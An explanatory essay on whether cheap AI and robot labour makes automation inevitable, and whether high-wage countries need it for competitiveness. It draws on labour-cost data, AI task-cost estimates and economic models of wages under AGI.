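# Cheap AI labour and economic competitiveness: is automation inevitable, and when is it necessary?

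## What do competitiveness, labour cost and automation mean here?

AI labour is work that AI systems or AI-controlled robots do and that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do. Arguments about it now overlap with an older argument about why factories left high-wage countries and what would bring them back. Two claims often appear together. The first is that AI and robots will supply abundant cheap labour, whatever anyone decides. The second is that high-wage countries must automate if they want their industry back. These claims are separate and need different evidence, although together they sound like a single case for automating as fast as possible.

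The first is the inevitability claim, which holds that competition will bring AI that replaces human labour, whatever people or governments decide. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) state it bluntly in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a start-up with a stake in the answer: it builds virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data meant to make the automation of all work possible, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*. They argue that a society can give up a technology when good substitutes exist, but not one that gives its adopters quick and overwhelming advantages. In their view, AI that fully substitutes for workers would be such a technology, so governments could delay it but not prevent it.

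The second is the necessity argument, which concerns high-cost economies, where hourly labour costs are well above those of their main manufacturing rivals. If a factory there uses as many hours of labour per product as a factory abroad, its product costs more and it loses customers. Wages are hard to cut, so the factory has to use machines to reduce the hours. On this view, reshoring (bringing production back from abroad) depends on automation.

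Either claim can be true without the other. If AI replaces most factory workers everywhere by 2045, a high-wage country might still have rebuilt much of its industry before then with a weaker currency, a tariff, or products that customers will pay extra for. Automation would have been inevitable but unnecessary for that purpose. And even if clothing production cannot return to the United States without sewing robots, the country may keep importing its clothes, either because no one builds a cheap enough robot or because Americans don't want the industry on those terms.

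### Competitiveness and tradable goods

A firm is competitive if it can sell at a profit against foreign rivals. Holding market share is not enough, because a firm with a patient owner or government support can do that for years while losing money. An industry is competitive if its firms, taken together, can sell at a profit against foreign rivals. Economists disagree about whether the term applies to a whole country, which cannot go out of business as a firm can.

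Low cost is one way to be competitive. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) also lists product image, quality, customer service, punctual delivery and the capacity to innovate. A buyer who needs a spare part by Thursday, for example, may pay more to avoid waiting six weeks for a cheaper one to arrive by ship.

Foreign rivals threaten only the producers of tradable goods, which firms can make in one country and sell in another. Cars, shirts and memory chips are tradable, while haircuts and most hospital care are not. *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, put the average cost of an hour of labour in March 2026 at $66.22 in private hospitals and $48.27 in manufacturing. Hospitals pay more, but a patient in Ohio with a broken leg would not normally go to Mexico for cheaper treatment. The necessity argument therefore does not apply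 directly to much of the work people do in rich countries. It applies indirectly, because factories also pay for local construction, haulage and repairs, and high costs there raise the price of their goods.

### Why high wages need not mean high costs

Germany's Federal Statistical Office says in *Hourly labour cost in manufacturing* that hourly labour cost covers direct pay, the employer's social insurance contributions and taxes on employment. In American manufacturing it is $48.27, of which $32.20 is wages and salaries. The other third is paid leave, bonuses, insurance, pensions and compulsory contributions.

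For competitiveness, though, the hourly figure matters less than what an employer gets for it. The usual measure is unit labour cost, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates as the ratio of hourly compensation to labour productivity, or output per hour:

unit labour cost = hourly labour cost ÷ output per hour

If a factory pays $30 an hour and each worker makes 6 units an hour, its labour cost is $5 a unit. A factory abroad that pays $5 an hour, with each worker making 1 unit an hour, has the same labour cost per unit, even though its hourly wage is one-sixth as high. The first factory's labour cost would fall to $4 a unit, below its competitor's, if each worker made 7.5 units an hour, and would rise to $6 if each made only 5.

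Real countries show the same pattern. Of Denmark, Germany and Latvia, Denmark has the highest labour cost per hour but the lowest per unit of output. *Arbeitskosten*, from the Austrian chamber of commerce (WKO), puts hourly labour costs for 2024 across the whole economy except farming at €50.1 in Denmark, €43.4 in Germany and €15.1 in Latvia. *Standortfaktoren* (2025), from KfW Research at Germany's state development bank, ranks countries by unit labour cost, with Germany set at 100, Denmark at 57 and Latvia at 109.

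Across a whole economy, "output" means money value, not a count of identical pieces, so Denmark's figure depends partly on what Danish factories make. An hour of work in a pharmaceutical plant, for example, produces a lot of value. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a Danish shirt factory could match a Latvian one.

People who think automation is necessary for competitiveness worry about Germany. Schröder (2025), in *The Cost Competitiveness of German Industry in Times of Considerable Uncertainty*, found that German manufacturing had unit labour costs 22% above the average of 27 other countries in 2024. German productivity was also above average, but not by enough to offset the higher wages. Schröder's remedies are innovation, which may include automation, and cost restraint, which does not require it.

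### The exchange rate

A firm earns and pays in its own currency, while its foreign customers compare prices in theirs. To compare unit labour costs across a border, one has to convert them:

unit labour cost in dollars = unit labour cost in local currency × dollars per unit of that currency

Suppose the foreign factory's $5 wage is paid as 500 units of local currency, at 100 to the dollar. If the currency falls to 125 to the dollar, the same wage is worth $4, and the labour cost of each unit produced also falls to $4. The high-wage factory must now make 7.5 units an hour to match that cost, even though the foreign factory's local wage and output per hour haven't changed. Bittschi and Meyer (2025), in *Relative Lohnstückkosten 2024 erneut deutlich gestiegen*, accordingly treat relative unit labour cost as a combined measure of changes in labour cost, productivity and the exchange rate.

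JILPT's *賃金・労働費用* (2026), a chapter of international wage and labour cost figures from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, lists the cost of an hour of manufacturing labour in Japan as ¥2,798 in 2010 and ¥2,863 in 2024, a rise of 2%. In dollars the cost fell from about $32 to about $19, because the yen lost much of its value. A Japanese factory worker cost about as much as an American one in 2010, but well under half as much by 2024. Exchange rates can outweigh changes in pay even within a single year. In 2022, South Korean manufacturing pay rose 8% in won but fell 4% in dollars.

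So a country can become a much cheaper place to produce without automating anything. But a government cannot weaken its currency just by ordering it, and a weak currency makes imported fuel, food and components more expensive for everyone who uses that currency.

### What an hour of factory labour costs

The figures below come from different years and sources, so small gaps between them mean little, but the large gaps are real. The figures for China and South Korea deserve less trust than the official ones because they come from a commercial data vendor, Intratec. They are taken from its *$55-an-Hour Labor Holds Germany at 21st of 33 in Industrial Competitiveness* (2026) and from the older sample figures in its *Industry Economics & Competitiveness*.

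| Country | Manufacturing labour cost per hour | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €48.30 (about $52) | 2024 | JILPT |
| United States | $48.27 | March 2026 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| South Korea | $28.66 | 2021 | Intratec |
| Japan | ¥2,863 (about $19) | 2024 | JILPT |
| China | under $7 | 2026 | Intratec |

The South Korean figure is old. Hourly manufacturing earnings there rose about 16% in won between 2021 and 2025, based on the OECD index in FRED's *Hourly Earnings* and the earlier values that JILPT reproduces. The won weakened over part of that time, so the rise in dollars was probably smaller. The Chinese figure is calculated from Intratec's estimate that a German worker costs about $55 an hour, more than eight times as much as a Chinese worker.

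The official figures for Mexico in the same compilation are an index of unit labour cost relative to competitors, with no dollar amounts. That index rose 37% between 2020 and 2024, and China's rose 31% between 2010 and 2024. Both countries have lost some of their cost advantage, though China at least still has a large one. An American factory would need roughly seven times the output per hour of a Chinese one to match it on labour cost alone.

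### The break-even wage

Whether a machine is worth buying depends on the cost of the labour it replaces. Let C be the yearly cost of owning and running the machine: its purchase price spread over its working life, plus interest, maintenance, power and software. Let H be the hours of human work it replaces in a year, and w the hourly cost of a worker. The machine is cheaper than the worker when C is less than w × H, or equivalently, when w is greater than C ÷ H. This threshold, C ÷ H, is called the break-even wage.

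Suppose a machine costs $60,000 a year and replaces 4,000 hours of work, roughly two full-time jobs. It breaks even when labour costs $15 an hour. If labour costs $30 an hour, the machine replaces $120,000 of labour and saves $60,000 a year. If labour costs $5 an hour, it replaces only $20,000 of labour and loses $40,000 a year. The machine can therefore be worth buying in one country but not in another with equal engineering skill and management, because their labour costs differ.

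The employer should compare the $15 with the full hourly labour cost, not with basic pay. In American manufacturing, basic pay is about two thirds of the full cost, so a worker who costs $15 an hour has a basic wage of about $10.

Small changes in how the factory uses the machine move the answer a good deal. If it stands idle half the time and replaces only 2,000 hours, the break-even wage doubles to $30. If someone has to spend 1,000 hours a year watching it and clearing jams, the net saving is 3,000 hours and the break-even wage is $20. At $15 the machine would pay in every country in the table except China. At $20 it would no longer pay in Japan, although it would have done so comfortably at the 2010 exchange rate. (This assumes a price in dollars. A Japanese firm buying a Japanese robot in yen would see no such change.)

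A machine can also pass this test without bringing any industry home, because the test compares the machine with a worker in the same country, while a reshored factory has to compete with one abroad. If workers in both countries use the same methods and make 1 unit an hour, labour might cost $30 a unit at home and $5 abroad. The machine cuts the home cost to $15, so it is worth buying, but the owner still loses the order to the foreign factory unless freight, tariffs or quality make up the other $10. To match the foreign factory on this cost alone, the machine would have to replace 12,000 hours of labour a year for the same $60,000, or cost only $20,000 a year.

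### Automation, augmentation and two kinds of work

Automation means having a machine or program do a task that a worker did before. Augmentation means using technology to make a worker more productive at a task the worker still does. Barnett and colleagues illustrate the difference with room cleaning. A vacuum cleaner augments the cleaner, who still has to be in the room. A robot that cleans by itself automates the job, so a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any cleaners. Barnett and colleagues expect AI mostly to augment workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, and to replace them in the long run.

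The distinction is about who or what does the task, not how many people keep their jobs. If a better tool lets each worker do twice as much and orders stay flat, the firm needs half the hours, and some people may lose their jobs even though no machine has taken over their task. Both kinds of technology lower unit labour cost. If the $30-an-hour worker goes from 6 units an hour to 7.5, the labour cost per unit falls from $5 to $4, whether a robot took over part of the job or a better tool sped up all of it. So the cost comparison shows that a high-cost factory needs more output per hour, but not that automation is the only way to get it.

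AI labour also comes in two forms with different costs. Some AI does desk work, such as designing parts, writing software, planning production and handling orders. It runs on computers in a data centre and can serve a new customer without anyone building a machine on the customer's premises. Robots do physical work, and somebody has to build, install and maintain each one. The virtual environments that Mechanize builds are for training AI to do desk work, even though the essay's example is a cleaning robot. A factory needs both kinds of work, so even if software schedules its welding cheaply, it still has to pay for the welding itself.

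The break-even cost therefore has to be calculated separately for each. In American manufacturing, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the cost of an hour of management and professional work at $81.75, and an hour of either production work or office support at $38.86. An AI system that replaced 2,000 hours of an engineer's work would save money if it cost less than about $163,500 a year. A robot that replaced 2,000 hours of production work would have to cost less than about $77,700 a year, including its share of installation and repairs.

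## How cheap is AI labour, and what limits its supply?

The break-even wage depends on what the machine costs, which people quote in three ways. AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. An employer who wants a finished design cares about the cost per completed task, including failed attempts and the time someone spends checking. A factory owner needs the hourly cost of a robot. Token prices have fallen extremely fast, but that alone doesn't make a finished design or an hour of welding cheap.

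### The price of a token

Token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or nearly threefold a year, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026). They halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier.

Buyers who are content with last year's quality now pay far less for it. Epoch AI, a research group, tracked the price of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Epoch AI is less sure that the fastest falls will continue, because they all came in the last year of its data.

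Prices also differ widely between models on sale at the same time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The programmer Willison (2026) highlighted a cheap Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which costs $0.14 and $0.27 for the same amounts. Reading 200,000 tokens and writing 20,000 would cost $2.40 with Claude Fable 5.2 and about 3 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

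*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of any given level of AI performance has dropped quickly, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more expensive models. It also cites estimates of the cost of getting one correct answer, which accounts for how often a model fails. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only about 3-fold a year on AIME 2024, a harder competition exam.

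### The cost of a finished task

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs each model on tests weighted towards multi-step work and divides the total cost by the number of tasks. In June 2026 the average was $0.04 a task for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $3.25 for Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model. Longer office tasks, which the company tests separately, cost more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports $17.79 a task for Claude Opus 5 and $22.30 for Claude Fable 5.

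The cost per task of top models goes up as well as down. In July, Claude Opus 5 matched Fable 5's overall score at a 26% lower cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 5*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, scored higher but cost $3.76 per task, 20% more than Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The price per output token hadn't changed, but Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens.

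These averages count every task a model attempts, including the ones it gets wrong, and they leave out the person who has to look at the result. Let c be the computing cost of one attempt, k the cost of checking it, and p the chance that it succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance, it takes 1 ÷ p attempts on average to get one success, so:

cost per success = (c + k) ÷ p

Suppose an attempt costs $2, a worker who costs $40 an hour spends 15 minutes checking it, and half of all attempts succeed. Each success then costs ($2 + $10) ÷ 0.5, or $24.

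| What changes | Cost per success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $24 |
| Computing becomes free | $20 |
| The success rate rises from 50% to 80% | $15 |
| Checking takes half as long | $14 |

Checking a task costs more than computing it whenever k is larger than c. With a checker who costs $40 an hour, checking becomes the larger cost after less than six minutes for Fable 5.1, at $3.76 a task, and after about four seconds for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.04. So for much office work, tokens are already a minor part of the cost, and cheaper tokens will not save much unless the model also becomes more reliable or its work becomes easier to check.

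A model with a low token price can therefore cost more per finished task. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) estimated the cost of a typical business task, including the human time spent on failures. The model with the lowest token price cost $5.83 per finished task, while Claude Opus 4.8, which has one of the highest, cost $2.56. This is investor research, and the ranking depends on how much human time PitchBook assumed each failure would take.

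### Costs on longer tasks

An AI model that was cheap on ten-minute tasks would not help an employer much if its costs soared on two-day ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes on half its attempts, based on how long the task takes a human. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years. In December 2025 the philosopher Ord asked, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, whether the cost per hour of human work replaced was growing too.

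Ord used a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against spending per task. A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour on that chart. The models cost between $0.40 and $40 for each hour of human work at their most economical, but far more near their limits. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 reached $350. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that the OpenAI figures relied on estimated prices and might be several times too high.

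The method probably also overstates the cost. A model's time horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the spending limit has to be high enough to pay for those. Dividing that limit by the shorter horizon gives an hourly rate that nobody pays. In METR's data on individual tasks, frontier models' successful runs near their time horizon cost much less, roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that share has not risen from one generation of models to the next.

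Reliability is the more serious problem on long tasks. *Agent economics*, an online essay from February 2026, combines computing costs with the assumption that the chance of success for an agent (a model that works through many steps by itself) falls exponentially as tasks get longer. Under this assumption, an agent that finishes half of all 4-hour tasks would finish a quarter of 8-hour tasks and an eighth of 12-hour tasks. If computing costs $2 for each hour of human work in the task and a person costs $60, one attempt costs a thirtieth of the human price. Ignoring the cost of checking its work, the agent is then cheaper as long as it succeeds more than one time in thirty, which it does on tasks of up to about 20 hours. Halving the computing cost raises that limit only to about 24 hours, but doubling the length of task that the agent finishes half the time, from 4 hours to 8, raises it to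 about 39.

The assumption that any serious mistake ends the attempt is harsh. An agent that tests its work as it goes can recover from some mistakes, and a manager can split a long job into stages and check each one.

### What AI can do at a desk

The best evidence on complete pieces of paid work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It covers 240 projects, mostly real jobs that freelancers had already done for clients, in fields such as architecture, product design, game development, animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the freelancer's finished product. The freelancers spent an average of 28.9 hours and charged an average of $633 per project, although half the projects cost $200 or less.

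An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to complete the whole project. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. They spend about 11 minutes on each judgement and agree with each other 94% of the time. The agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Nearly half of the AI products were of poor quality, over a third were incomplete, and about 18% had corrupted files. Some videos ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Anthropic reports 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for its own Fable 5.1, which had come out only in September. Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper per token than Fable 5.1. If the two models used the same number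 of tokens on a project, the computing cost per success would be about 65% lower with Fable 5.2, mostly because of its higher success rate.

If an attempt costs $17.79, as on the long office tasks above, and 11.4 minutes of checking at $60 an hour costs $11.40, the cost formula gives about $1,170 per accepted project at a 2.5% success rate, well above the average freelancer's price. At 41.3%, it gives about $71. A 29-hour project could easily use more computing than an office task, but even at $100 an attempt, each accepted project would cost only about $270 at the higher success rate.

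Repeated attempts will not help when a project is beyond the agent's abilities, so a client would still need to hire a freelancer then. Trying the AI first and hiring a freelancer whenever it failed would cost about $400 a project on average, compared with $633 for always hiring a freelancer. The saving might be smaller, because agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025 but earned only 1.2% of the total pay on offer.

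Freelancers in the index earned about $22 an hour, roughly a quarter of what an hour of management and professional work costs an American manufacturer. AI that can undercut these freelancers can undercut an expensive employee by much more, provided it can do that employee's job. But the index leaves out much of what employees do, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve physical work, talking to the client or working in a team. The evidence therefore supports using cheap AI labour for a large minority of self-contained desk projects, with a person checking the result, but doesn't yet support replacing a whole engineering or purchasing department.

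### The hourly cost of a robot

AI companies sell tokens at a list price, whereas the owner of a robot has to work out its hourly cost. Suppose a robot arm costs $50,000, and the factory spends another $100,000 on grippers, safety fencing, programming and installation. Spread over ten years, the $150,000 comes to $15,000 a year. Interest, maintenance and electricity add $9,000 a year. The robot then costs $6 an hour if it works two shifts (4,000 hours a year) and $12 if it works only one.

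Halving the price of the arm would lower the two-shift cost from $6 to about $5.40, while halving the cost of everything around the arm would lower it to $4.75. In a factory like this one, AI that lets a robot learn a job without weeks of programming would save more than a cheaper robot. Such AI would matter most in factories that change products often. If this factory had to spend $30,000 on reprogramming every two years, its hourly cost would rise to $9.75.

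Makers of humanoid robots hope to avoid much of that spending by building machines that can use tools and workstations designed for people. But a robot's hourly cost can be compared directly with a worker's only if the robot works as fast as the worker. A humanoid that costs $4 an hour and works at half a person's speed costs $8 for each hour of human work it replaces, and someone still has to deal with its mistakes.

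Because of those mistakes, robots have to meet a much higher standard than AI does in desk work. A robot that handles 500 parts an hour and fumbles 1% of them stops five times an hour. If a worker needs two minutes to clear each stop, that takes ten minutes of labour an hour, which is manageable for a factory. If the robot fumbled 35% of the parts, clearing the stops would take almost six workers.

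AI is improving quickly at controlling robots, at least in simulation. On RoboDojo Sim, a test that Anthropic ran itself, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. But simulated robots don't wear out their grippers or crack parts by dropping them, and 65% is far below the reliability a production line needs. Industrial robots already do well at repetitive work such as welding car bodies, because engineers arrange the parts and the workspace around the machine. Cheap AI labour for less orderly factory jobs, such as handling cloth or fitting cables, is plausible, but scores on desk projects and simulated tasks aren't evidence that it is available yet.

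### Why abundant AI labour need not be cheap

Copying software costs almost nothing, but every hour of AI labour occupies chips and uses electricity. While chips are scarce, their price depends on what other customers will pay for them. Suppose an hour on a set of chips can produce either legal work worth $100 or clerical work worth $25. A law firm will outbid the clerk's employer, so the clerk will keep the job even though AI could do it.

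Better models also give buyers more reasons to use computing power. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, lists three causes of rising costs: larger models, longer chains of reasoning, and agents that run 20 to 100 rounds of work per task. Buyers can also pay for higher effort settings. Claude Fable 5.1 uses 11 times as many tokens on its highest setting as on its lowest, and Artificial Analysis found that moving from the second-highest setting to the highest raised its score from 65 to 66 and its cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. If the price of a token halves and a firm uses three times as many, its bill rises by half and it needs three times the computing capacity.

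The world's existing computing power is small compared with that of the human workforce, at least by one rough measure. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, the computers are equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and matching a billion workers would take 10,000 to a million times as much computing power. The true requirement may be far lower, because AI does not have to imitate a brain to write a report. The estimate of capacity also dates from early 2023. Still, the price one firm pays for its engineers' computing may not hold if every firm tries to buy as much.

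Korinek and Suh (2024) point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that chips and the factories that make them are likely to be the bottleneck in the short run, though people can build more of both. Rare-earth minerals and land are harder to expand. Robots also need motors, gearboxes, sensors and batteries. Firms need what Korinek and Suh call organisational capital, meaning investment in new ways of working. A company that buys an excellent design agent gains little if its approval process still takes six weeks, so use of AI and profit from it can both lag well behind test scores.

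### What scarce computing power means for wages

Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, formally models the long-run consequences under two premises. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of useful work with computers, given enough computing power. The second is that computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end.

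Under these premises the economy eventually automates all "bottleneck" work, the work that has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, such as energy production and logistics. People can still do that work alongside AI, but their pay then depends on how much computing power they save:

wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to do the same work

If the computing power to replace an hour of someone's work rents for $20, an employer will not pay that person more than $20 for that hour. The cost of computing therefore caps wages but does not push them to zero. Work that is not a bottleneck, such as hospitality or crafts, may stay with people, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost.

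Growth no longer raises that ceiling. In an economy with 1,000 units of computing power and a workforce that can do the work of 100 units, workers receive 100 ÷ 1,100 of all income, or 9%. If computing power grows to 10,000 units, output rises about ninefold, but workers earn the same total, now 1% of income. In the model, labour's share of income eventually approaches zero.

The speed of automation and its effect on wages depend on what holds automation back. If the constraint is computing power, firms automate gradually as they acquire more of it, and total wages rise in the meantime. If the constraint is know-how, firms automate a job as soon as an AI system can do it, and the wages of people with that skill can drop suddenly. Desk work in 2026 looks closer to the second case, because paying for more computing power will not fix most of the projects that agents fail, and the projects they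 can do already cost far less than hiring a freelancer. That could change if many firms tried to automate at once and bid up the price of chips.

Korinek and Suh model the transition as a race between automation and investment. They rank all tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, with capital (machines of every kind, including computers) able to do everything below a line that moves up over time. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

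capital ÷ labour > share of tasks automated ÷ share not automated

Their simulation starts with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour and 61% of tasks automated. With that much capital, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks. If capital doubled first, the threshold would rise to 90%. Wages therefore depend on how quickly the economy builds machines as well as on what the machines can do.

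| Scenario | Assumption about automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise along with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
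| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, after which many hard tasks remain | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

Scarce materials make the outlook worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed input, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The fixed input limits the building of new machines, so investment can't keep up with automation. A shortage of computers alone has a more temporary effect, because the very high returns that computer owners earn at first attract investment until the extra returns disappear.

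Restrepo concludes that total wages after AGI will be at least as high as before it, while wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. These results conflict less than they seem to, because they have different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power, in which workers produce everything by themselves. Workers as a group can't earn less than they did in that economy, because they could always go back to producing without AI. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which workers already earn more because they have plenty of machines to work with. In their model, wages are the same with full automation as with none but higher in between, and the collapse is a fall from that peak. Restrepo's conclusion fails if workers need land or energy that the AI economy can outbid them for.

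Neither model gives a date for cheap automated factory labour. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a job requires, and treats computing power and energy as a single bundle. The ceiling on an assembly worker's wage would also have to include the robot's hourly cost. Even if computing were free, a robot that cost $12 an hour to own and run would not push that worker's wage below $12.

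## Does competition make the replacement of human labour inevitable?

Restrepo, Korinek and Suh all assume that firms will replace workers wherever a machine does the job more cheaply. Barnett and colleagues also argue that no government could hold firms back for long. This is a version of technological determinism, which *Acting Upon Us* (Tudge and Schmitt, 2026) defines as the idea that technology alone shapes society and therefore history. It reports that scholars who study how technology and society affect each other have conclusively rejected this idea. But even if the general theory is wrong, competition could still force one particular technology on everyone, so Barnett and colleagues' argument has to be judged on its own steps.

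### The argument of Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can slow the water with barriers, but it still reaches the valley floor.

They first argue from simultaneous invention that every invention depends on earlier ones, and that once those exist, someone soon takes the next step. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain built jet engines independently in the late 1930s. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. AI fits the pattern too. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

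Isolated societies also arrive at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separate from Europe for over 10,000 years, yet they had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies, as Spain did. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, so societies have little choice in how to solve it.

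Attempts to suppress useful technologies have failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years.

Nuclear power and human cloning look like counterexamples. Barnett and colleagues reply that Americans could do without nuclear power because they had coal, oil, gas and dams. They say nuclear weapons are the better comparison, because these have no substitute and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit them. They concede that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but say it is too early to tell. Even fully developed, cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage,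 and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

The last step of the argument applies this to work. A machine can in principle do any task, so a country without advanced AI would quickly fall far behind. Tools that only assist people would not be enough because, as in the room-cleaning example, each one still needs a person to use it.

Mechanize sells the automation that its founders predict. Its launch announcement, which the blogger Mowshowitz reproduces in *You Better Mechanize*, put the potential market at the $18 trillion a year that American workers earn, and its founders' essay ends by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". In *Technocalvinism*, the most detailed published reply, Drago objects that people who thought their cause inevitable would not need to recruit for it. This objection is weaker than it seems, because automation could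 be inevitable without its date being fixed, and Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to bring the date forward. Drago also has an interest, as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual users and competes for the same engineers.

### What the historical examples support

The claim that AI will replace human labour combines four predictions: that someone will invent AI able to do people's jobs, that firms will use it widely, that they will use it to replace people rather than just assist them, and that this will happen soon. Most of the examples support only one or two of these predictions.

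| Case | What happened | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting, jet engine, telephone | Separate inventors succeeded at almost the same time | Invention |
| Aztecs and Spanish | Similar farms, cities and armies, but no Aztec carts | Invention, but not wide use |
| Printing, industrial machinery, encryption | Spread despite government restrictions | Wide use |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them | Invention, but not wide use |
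| American nuclear power | Restrictions held, since other fuels were available | None of the four |
| Human cloning | Restraint has held for about a generation | None of the four so far |

There is good evidence that invention is inevitable. If Hall had never lived, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, and if one AI company closed tomorrow, its rivals would carry on. But the list of examples is biased, because it can include only things that someone invented, and not the feasible devices that no one ever built. Drago also points to decisions that made AI arrive sooner: Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy would have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. Without those decisions, capable AI might have come years later, though it is hard to believe it would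 never have come.

Wide use of a technology is less certain. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, and the Incas loaded llamas but never harnessed them to pull anything. Some historians attribute the absence of carts to a lack of suitable animals. Drago disagrees, since people can push carts themselves. If the historians are right, carts were absent for the same reason that low-wage factories don't use robots. The technology existed but wasn't worth using under local conditions.

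Nuclear weapons are an awkward example for the same reason. Many more than nine countries could build them, but most of those countries have chosen not to. Barnett and colleagues could reply that a few nuclear powers are enough to change every country's security, and that a few automated countries might likewise be enough to take customers from all the others. But that argument concerns rivalry between countries, not whether everyone ends up using a technology.

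Their explanation of nuclear power is that good substitutes make a technology easy to restrict. This raises a further difficulty, because people can substitute for AI labour. People are an expensive substitute on a self-contained desk project, where AI can already cost a small fraction of a freelancer's fee. But people are still the better choice for fitting cables inside a car, so by the same rule a government should be able to restrict cable-fitting robots without much trouble, at least for now.

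Governments can also increase the supply of substitutes. Solar and wind power could not compete with coal at first, and governments subsidised them until they could, which Drago takes as proof that societies can steer technology. *Doesn't framing the disruption as inevitable shut down debate* (2026), from the think tank RethinkX, describes a case in which a ban came before the substitutes. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed a compulsory timetable for ending the use of CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that destroy ozone, and the chemical industry developed replacements in order to comply. Countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, even though the knowledge of how to make CFCs still exists.

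Drago calls the whole argument unfalsifiable because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up must not have offered a decisive advantage. Measuring the advantage beforehand avoids this problem, and for AI labour this can be done by comparing costs. Cloning then becomes an untested case, as Barnett and colleagues say it is. But in the failures they list, one government or a few tried to restrict printing, machinery and encryption while others were free to go ahead. These examples show that a country cannot stop a valuable technology by itself, but they are little evidence of what countries could do together.

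Almost nothing on the list concerns the replacement of people. RethinkX offers a closer parallel in the horse, which carried or pulled most road traffic until cars took over almost all of it within fifteen years. But workers, unlike horses, can vote, join unions and learn new jobs, so the comparison is a poor guide to what governments would allow.

Barnett and colleagues give no date in the essay. In a 2025 interview that Mowshowitz discusses, Besiroglu and Erdil did not expect an AI remote worker able to do literally everything until 2040 to 2045. AI's success rate on freelance projects has jumped since then, which makes those dates look late for desk work, but not for factory work.

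### Replacing workers or assisting them

A hotel will replace its cleaners with robots only if the robots are cheaper. Suppose a cleaner costs $20 an hour and takes half an hour to clean a room, using $2 worth of equipment. A robot then has to clean the room for less than $12. If better equipment cuts the time to 15 minutes at the same $2, the robot has to do it for less than $7. Better tools for cleaners therefore postpone full automation, and the result depends partly on whether those tools or robots attract more research.
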